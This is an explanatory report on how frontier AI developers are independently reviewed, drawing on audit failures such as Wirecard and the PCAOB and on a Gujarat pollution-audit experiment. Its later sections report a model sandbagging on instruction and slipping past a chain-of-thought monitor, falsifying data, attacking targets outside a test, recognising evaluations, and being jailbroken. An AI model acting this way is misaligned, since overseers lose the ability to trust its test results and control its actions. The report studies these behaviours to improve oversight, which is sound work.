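| What follows from a bad finding? | Private demands, then restrictions or a public order, if the agency decides to act | The regulator can order repairs, compensation or an investigation |

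## Choosing, paying and checking the reviewer

Frontier AI developers choose their own reviewers, much as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, and the reviewers depend on them for money, access or both. A favourable report may still be accurate, but auditor capture can happen in at least six ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

### Six channels of capture

Selection can distort reviews even if no reviewer changes its judgement. A company that is free to choose will tend to prefer a reviewer it expects to be lenient, so strict reviewers will get less work. The clearest sign is that a company changes reviewers after an unfavourable report, or sounds out several before hiring one. Outsiders can notice this only if the company has to disclose which reviewers it approached. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers sometimes don't even name the reviewer they hired.

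If fees and repeat business distort a reviewer's judgement once it has the job, its reports should be most favourable to the clients that bring in the most money. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a test of this by Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. One agency took its fees from the companies it rated and the other from investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

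Side work is other business that the reviewer sells to the same company. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. An auditor with that much other work to lose has a reason to avoid findings that would upset the client. A high ratio of other fees to audit fees is therefore a warning sign, but outsiders can see it only if someone publishes the figures.

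A reviewer who hopes to work for the company later may go easy on it. One could test for this by checking whether reviewers who moved to a company had written milder last reports on it than colleagues who stayed. In frontier AI, review organizations and developers recruit from the same small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in developers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only the lead auditor from holding shares in the company under review, and have everyone else declare theirs.

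A reviewer that charges nothing can still depend on the developer for access. METR couldn't repeat its eleven weeks at Anthropic without another invitation. Criticism that appears in drafts but not in the published report would be a sign of trouble. So would a developer that stops inviting a reviewer after a harsh report, though it could have other reasons.

Shared outlook is the hardest source of bias to detect, because the reviewer sincerely agrees with the company and nothing in the reviewer's financial accounts would reveal it. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The best test is to give the same evidence to someone with a different background and compare the conclusions. Outlook can also bias a reviewer against the company, for instance if the reviewing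 organization recruits mainly people who already think AI is very dangerous.

Most of these signs are patterns across many reviews, and frontier AI has had too few reviews to identify such patterns with much confidence. For now, readers mostly have to judge a review by how the reviewer was chosen, paid and checked, rather than by the record of past reviews.

### What EY missed at Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth more than Deutsche Bank when it joined the country's main share index in 2018. EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash in Asian bank accounts probably didn't exist. It filed for insolvency three days later.

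Auditors normally check a company's cash by asking the bank directly. The *Financial Times* reported that EY, Wirecard's auditor, had for years failed to do this with a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold up to €1 billion. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY has said that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, which is probably true, but it had still missed a routine check.

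Fees alone don't explain the failure very well. Wirecard was a small client for EY, though it may have mattered a good deal to the partners who handled it. Past opinions also create pressure, because an auditor that discovers missing cash in its sixth year has to explain its opinions from the first five.

In October 2019, after critical articles in the *Financial Times*, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG reported the following April that it couldn't get the evidence to confirm much of the company's profit or about €1 billion of its cash. Wirecard was paying KPMG, but KPMG had specific allegations to examine, no earlier opinion on these accounts to defend, and investors waiting for its answer. Under those conditions, a reviewer can still report bad news about the company that pays it.

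The public bodies that might have caught the problem earlier did poorly. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The head of the office that oversees auditors lost his job after telling parliament he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's work. In 2023 that office fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as listed firms and banks.

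### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that better incentives make reviewers more honest comes from factories in western India. From 1996, a court-ordered scheme in Gujarat required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator.

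Under the scheme, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

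The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of the plants under a new system, which changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
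3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced and covered the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days later.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

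Near the end, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could check the honesty of the ordinary audits. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

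The new system made such false reports about 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and also reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued. The auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit more than twice as often as the back-check readings did.

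Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, which falls to 0.11 when the most extreme readings are capped. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's enforcement record, since better information changed behaviour where plants expected someone to act on it. The regulator issued closure warnings or had the power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases just above it.

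The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the incentive helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that part. They also warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

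### When staying quiet pays

A simple calculation shows why the Gujarat changes reinforce each other. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem at a client. If it reports the problem, it loses the client and $3 million in future profit. If it stays quiet, it keeps the client, but a back-check may prove that it hid the problem, which would lead to $20 million in fines and lost business. If the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is $1 million. That is less than the $3 million it would lose by reporting, so a purely self-interested auditor would stay quiet.

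Reporting becomes the better choice when:

**chance of proof × penalty > profit lost by reporting**

With these figures, the chance has to exceed 3 ÷ 20, or 15 per cent.

| Invented case | Profit lost by reporting | Penalty | Chance of proof | Expected penalty | Auditor's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $3m | $20m | 5% | $1m | Stay quiet |
| More back-checks | $3m | $20m | 20% | $4m | Report |
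| Larger penalty | $3m | $80m | 5% | $4m | Report |
| More back-checks, but the auditor has only $10m to lose | $3m | $10m | 20% | $2m | Stay quiet |
| More back-checks, but half are inconclusive | $3m | $20m | 10% | $2m | Stay quiet |
| Someone else assigns the auditor at a fixed fee | $0.5m | $20m | 5% | $1m | Report |

A severe penalty can replace frequent checks on an auditor's work, but only if the auditor has enough to lose. A small nonprofit can't pay $80 million, so the threat of such a fine would deter it no more than the threat of losing everything it has. Taking the choice of auditor away from the client works even when checks are rare, because the auditor then gives up little by being honest.

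Many auditors would report the problem even if doing so lost them money. The calculation also doesn't apply to reviewers who miss a problem because they share the developer's outlook, since they aren't knowingly hiding anything.

### Back-checks where reviewers are few and measurements disputed

A lottery between reviewers achieves little if only one or two groups can do a particular test. The Gujarat researchers had dozens of audit firms to choose from, and more firms wanted to take part than the study needed. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. At the start of 2026, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Groups in this field also specialise. Apollo concentrates on deception by models, and SecureBio on biological risks.

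It would still help if someone other than the developer assigned the reviewer, though perhaps for several years at a time rather than one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business, as one clearly would with a frontier developer.

Disputed measurements are a bigger obstacle. Two competent AI evaluators can get quite different scores from the same model if one gives it better tools or more attempts, whereas two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. A higher score on a back-check may therefore show only that the second team tried harder, which is the inconclusive case in the table. Paying reviewers for accuracy is also premature, because there is no agreed true value to judge their results against.

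A second team could check the first team's honesty and thoroughness separately. To check honesty, it could rerun some of the first team's tests from that team's records, on the same version of the model. To check thoroughness, it could start again with its own methods, and nobody would treat a different result as misconduct. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues propose having a second auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit, and measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

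A regulator could also test reviewers by planting a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They didn't need this in Gujarat, but it may work better for AI than for factories. A regulator could have a model trained with a known hidden flaw and include it among the real models it gives to reviewers, so that the right answer would be beyond dispute. A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so a pass would be only moderately reassuring, but repeated failures would be hard to explain away.

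Both methods give confidential material to more people, which developers will resist. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Even a perfectly honest reviewer of an AI system will change less if nobody has to act on the report.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditors of listed companies. Congress created this nonprofit in 2002, after Enron collapsed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. Each year the PCAOB inspects the audit firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects the others at least every three years.

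PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits, mostly ones they consider risky and a few at random. They examine selected parts of the work, often how the auditor checked the client's revenue. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the report. A finding there means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been right. Other sections cover lesser breaches of the rules and possible breaches of independence, according to the PCAOB's *2026 inspections procedures*.

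*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates, which the PCAOB published in August. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
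| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors tend to select risky audits, so these rates probably overstate how common poor work is, but they are still uncomfortably high for the two smaller firms. The rate for all inspected firms was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in the next round, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

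EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions the results in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent rather than 8. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board, or less probably the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed.

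He admits that this is speculation. Thomson Reuters notes that the Big Four's rate was 12 per cent in 2020, so a low figure has a precedent. But the objections that firms raise to draft reports are confidential by law, so outsiders can't settle the question. This secrecy makes the overseer as hard for the public to check as the reviewers it oversees. A company's audit committee can ask its own auditor what changed between the draft and the final report, and Kramer thinks Congress could demand an answer too.

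### Criticism that stays secret for a year

Part II of a PCAOB inspection report covers weaknesses in how an audit firm controls the quality of its audits in general. The PCAOB first publishes the report without these criticisms. By law, they stay secret permanently if the firm deals with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months (*15 USC 7214*, OpenJurist). Otherwise the PCAOB publishes them, as it did in September 2026 when it released further parts of two old reports (PCAOB, 2026).

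The rule gives a firm a strong reason to fix its problems, since doing so avoids the embarrassment altogether. But for at least a year, investors rely on a firm whose weaknesses only the regulator knows. They also can't tell which clients had the deficient audits. The PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* explains that the board decided in its early days not to name them.

A similar rule could work for some criticisms of an AI developer, such as poor record-keeping. A year would usually be too long, because a developer can release a model and replace it in that time. The rule would also be wrong for a danger that users need to know about immediately.

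### How KPMG got hold of the inspection plans

Inspections measure ordinary work only if the firm doesn't know which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG had done badly in its inspections, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB. Sweet brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Another former inspector who joined KPMG later got more lists from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the lists to recheck the paperwork for the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived.

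The scheme came to light in early 2017, after a KPMG partner reported it. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

The leak was possible because Sweet had already changed employers and Wada wanted to. An AI evaluator who joins a developer could likewise bring private test questions or knowledge of what the reviewers plan to examine next. A waiting period before such moves helps only if it lasts longer than the information stays useful. The evaluator's old employer can make the information outdated sooner by changing its tests after each departure.

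### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB has become weaker since 2025. That year the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The new chairman is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Kramer notes that the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant also used to work at EY, the firm whose results improved most. He wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about EY.

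The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than in 2025, and it has cut about 5 per cent of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant. Enforcement has dropped much further. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed cases about audit work in 2025 before the previous chair left in July and five in the rest of the year.

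In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). But it is still pursuing enforcement, and in November it set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct, according to Prickett's *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (2026).

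Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. They would let several governments appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government could capture it. This precaution looks sensible given the PCAOB's recent history, although several governments would take longer than one to make decisions.

### How AI reviewers earn their living

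METR relies mainly on donations and doesn't charge developers for its evaluations. Apollo Research also started with philanthropic grants. Companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which test how well a model's safeguards resist attack, sell their services to developers, as do the firms that issue ordinary computer security certificates. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay its outside testers, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

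A reviewer funded by donations can avoid charging developers fees, but it may still have conflicts of interest. AVERI, the nonprofit institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, is unusually open about its own. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists an AI insurer and several current and former employees of frontier developers among its donors. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. No donor provides most of the money, and AVERI mainly researches auditing rather than conducting audits. But if developers' employees donate money they made from company shares, a reviewer can depend on the industry's success even if it charges developers nothing.

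In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, AVERI and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires that payment not depend on the outcome of the evaluation. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and must be free to choose their own methods. Reports must also state who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication.

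AEF-1 would have helped readers of many past evaluations, but it mostly requires disclosure and doesn't stop a developer from choosing a friendly reviewer or dropping a critical one. The evaluators wrote it themselves and have no inspectors to enforce it. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard".

Brundage and colleagues would add several rules from finance. A firm that audits a developer shouldn't also sell it consulting, and people who move between an auditor and a developer should wait before working on related matters. If that would exclude too many experts, a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction.

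They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client, but the limits used in other fields would be hard for some AI reviewers to meet. In those fields, concern often begins when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. If all its clients are the same size, a reviewer needs at least seven to stay below 15 per cent and ten to stay at 10 per cent. A reviewer that works only for the leading frontier developers would struggle to find that many, so it would have to take on other work or accept a higher limit.

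### Who else could pay

Under a pooled levy, all developers would pay into a fund that pays the reviewers. A levy already funds the PCAOB, although it pays for the inspectors and not for the audits. That levy comes to $306 million for 2026, of which listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could greatly expand AI auditing.

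The objection to a levy is that whoever sets it gains power over the reviewers. The SEC cut the PCAOB's levy by 18.4 per cent in one year. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described the levy as a kind of tax on public companies and the budget as an important part of the SEC's control over the board. An AI levy would fall on far fewer companies, all with good reason to lobby for a smaller one.

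A regulator could instead appoint the reviewer and bill the developer, as British regulators can do with skilled person reviews. This prevents the developer from choosing a lenient reviewer. But governments buy AI for their armed forces and want their country's developers to stay ahead of foreign ones, so they may not always welcome unfavorable findings either.

Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they care only about losses they would have to cover. If a policy paid out at most $500 million, for example, the insurer would lose the same amount from a $500 million accident as from a $50 billion one. It would have little reason to pay for research into the larger accident, which is the kind that worries people most about frontier AI. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base prices, and some have asked regulators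 to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these models, but wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. There has been little so far. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire an external auditor by 31 December will apparently each choose and pay their own.

Who chooses the reviewer probably matters more than who pays. If a third party appoints the reviewer and the price is fixed, the developer can pay for the review but can't reward leniency with another contract. Governments could adopt that rule without first setting up a fund or waiting for an insurance market to develop. Reviewers would also need a legal right of access, or the developer could punish a strict one by showing it less the next time.

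## Deciding what the reviewer of an AI developer may see

A reviewer with a legal right of access would still have to decide what to ask for. It makes sense to start from the developer's claim and work back to the evidence that could disprove it. A claim about what a model can do needs different evidence from a claim about how the company behaved, and more access to the model helps test only some claims.

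Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a reviewer sends the model requests and reads its answers. The developer may also provide the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests. With gray-box access, the reviewer can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the scores for possible next words, and can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data). With white-box access, the reviewer can examine and change everything, including the model's activations, the internal signals it produces while processing a request. Access to internal records, such as test results and minutes of decisions, is separate from these levels.

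People use these labels loosely. Brundage and colleagues include next-word scores in a package they call black-box, while OpenAI describes testers as having gray-box access when they can see which safeguard blocked a request. A list of what the reviewer could do is more informative than the label.

| Claim | Black-box access adds | Gray-box access adds | White-box access adds | Internal records add |
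|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't do a dangerous task | What the model does when asked, with and without refusals | Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, and more precise estimates | Signs of abilities that questioning misses altogether | What the model could have learned, and whether the company's tests were sound |
| The safeguards work | An outside attacker's view of the product | Which safeguard stopped an attack, so testers can aim at weak points | Separate tests of each filter | Error rates, past incidents and products without the safeguard |
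| The company followed its release rules | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Help in confirming that the company released the model it tested | Dated decisions, the evidence available at the time and any exceptions |

### Claim one: the model can't do a dangerous task

A single success disproves the claim that a model lacks an ability, but failures can't fully prove it, because the reviewer may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have refused to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, gives an example. On a 60-question test of the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. A reviewer who could query only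 the version that refused questions couldn't tell whether the model knew more than the experts.

Sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, is harder to detect. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from about 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught less than 11 per cent of the sandbagged answers. The same monitor had caught nearly all the sandbagged answers from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions and may not sandbag on its own initiative, but the experiment shows that a reviewer can't rule out sandbagging by reading the chain of thought. A reviewer could also check by fine-tuning the model or working on its activations. Charnock and colleagues cite studies in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning had missed.

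Internal records can reveal that a test was flawed. Astra scored zero on a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI's staff had read transcripts from the test and found that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" that each question had only one right answer. An outsider who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect the flaw.

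### Claim two: the safeguards work

Reviewers test safeguards by trying to get around them. Four private firms did this for Astra with gray-box access. OpenAI says that seeing where each attack failed let the firms search for weak points far more systematically than an ordinary user could. None of them found a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak) that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

A reviewer can't learn from attacking one product whether another has the same protection. OpenAI introduced a monitor that looks for harmful actions Astra takes without the user's permission. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor in one of its programming interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time, and in another it can't automatically pause certain requests. If OpenAI hadn't disclosed these gaps, a reviewer would have needed a list of products and their safeguards to find them.

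Technical secrets can also affect a reviewer's conclusion. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) judged that monitoring the reasoning of the most advanced models was likely to work. This judgment relied partly on non-public information about the models' architecture, which showed that they couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, a limit no ordinary user could have established.

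Such a conclusion can become outdated quickly, however. In September the British AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without any written reasoning, rating difficulty by how long problems take people. Astra's "time horizon" was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The architectural limit may still hold, but a model can now do much more without writing anything a monitor could read.

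### Claim three: the company followed its own release rules

OpenAI says that its staff couldn't use Astra widely until the model passed an alignment evaluation, and that the company paused internal work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. A reviewer couldn't confirm either statement by questioning Astra. They would need the date and result of the evaluation, the date access widened, and a list of the paused work.

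A company's records may not match what it did, so Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to compare release checklists and decision records with what staff in several departments say in interviews. A reviewer who spoke to only one team at Boeing could have missed the facts that made MCAS dangerous.

### What a run of clean tests can establish

Developers and reviewers often report that a model passed a large number of tests without a failure. Simple arithmetic shows how much comfort to take from this. If a model fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5 per cent:

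**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 3,000 clean tests, a reviewer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If it failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

Popular models are used so much that even a rate of one in 1,000 can mean many cases. For the last column of this table, we assume, purely for illustration, that people give the model this kind of task 2 million times a day.

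| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 6 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the reviewer hasn't shown that it is. For a failure that could kill people, 2,000 possible cases a day would be unacceptable. Testing alone can't easily establish a low enough rate, because 6 million independent tests are impractical for most purposes. If a reviewer writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, the 3,000 results provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

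The calculation also depends on two conditions. The first is that the tests resemble real use. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data. According to OpenAI, Astra did so in none of 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The formula therefore puts the failure rate below about 1 in 6,700. But without that explanation, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about eleven times that limit. The formula's limit was correct for the first prompt, but not all users include such an explanation.

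The British institute found a larger effect of this kind. It gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and in 2 of 500 when they said more explicitly that it was off limits, so a developer could truthfully report either figure.

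Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Astra's chain of thought included references to being evaluated in 41 per cent of Apollo's samples at one high-effort setting and 51 per cent at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given this level of awareness and the limited time.

Developers have material for more realistic tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of them, far below Apollo's figures. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour and none at the most severe level. By the same formula, misbehaviour at that level should occur in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 such tasks, if the monitor misses none. A reviewer with access to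 these tasks could rerun a sample and check the monitor's judgements.

### Whether the tested model is the one people use

The second condition is that the reviewer tested the model and safeguards that the company deployed. In April 2026, the British institute found a jailbreak that worked across GPT-5.5's safeguards in just six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the institute couldn't verify the final configuration. Its finding applied to a system that OpenAI had since changed, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the released version was fixed.

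Models also change after release. According to the OpenAI system card, its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a published safety evaluation still applies to the model a company is serving. An evaluation passes only if it identifies the exact version tested, that version is still available to outside users, and the method is described in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

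Outsiders can't see whether a company has altered a model's weights or standing instructions, or whether it sends some requests to a different model. A reviewer with more access could find out. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording a statistical signature of the tested model and comparing it with the deployed one. They also want conclusions to lapse automatically when the model or its safeguards change significantly, though nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count.

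More time for testing can make this problem worse. The EU's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues note that the developer may change the model considerably in that time. But evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong in three weeks or less. A practical compromise is to do the long evaluation on an early version and then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

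### When a correct finding misleads about the company

A reviewer can test the right model properly and still mislead readers about the company if someone treats a finding about one part as if it described the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The first is portfolio blindness, in which the reviewer examines the best-known or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. In September, less than three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI released two cheaper models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It tested all three against a set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, with its other safeguards switched off. Astra gave a safe response 97 per cent of the time, Sol 86 per cent and Luna 74 per cent. Astra's score therefore doesn't represent the whole family, although the cheaper models aren't necessarily more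 dangerous, because they may also be less capable of causing harm.

Configuration drift happens when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. A company might connect the model to a new tool, loosen a filter or change which requests go to which model. Each change can look minor to the engineers who make it and still invalidate an earlier finding.

Parts that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. A model may refuse to plan an attack but help with each step if a user asks about the steps in separate conversations. OpenAI warns that users could split harmful work this way across sessions, accounts and products. Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk under strong controls.

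The fourth error concerns security. A company may protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters that impressed the reviewer. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have lost research secrets to theft.

They conclude that reviewers should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. That is the right goal, but a small team that tries to cover everything may not examine any of it well. A narrow review is still useful if the reviewers state in their conclusion which system, version and safeguards they tested, and make clear that they didn't look at the rest.

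### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a reviewer's conclusion deserves. Each level gives the reviewer all the access of the level below, plus more. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and access | What the reviewer can detect | What the reviewer can miss | Rough cost |
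|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, with limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents or safeguards | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; gray-box access, internal safety documents and interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; breaches of policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
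| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, for instance through compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, short-notice inspections and physical checks of hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

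The sample conclusions show how the levels differ. At AAL-1, a reviewer might write that a three-week evaluation through the programming interface found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the reviewer could say that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the reviewer could say that it sees all major training runs and that records of computing use rule out a secret run above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the reviewer could confirm, even allowing for attempts to cheat, that the company had kept to limits on dangerous fine-tuning.

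Each conclusion still rests on some trust. An AAL-1 reviewer takes most of the company's statements at face value, and an AAL-2 reviewer assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. AAL-3 conclusions depend on the monitoring working and on at least one of the reviewers being honest and competent. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the company pay the reviewers. AAL-4 was developed partly for international agreements, such as one in which the United States and China would each need proof that the other was complying.

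Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. One example they give of a "leading" company is any that built a system within three months of the best in the past year. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if serious investment began soon.

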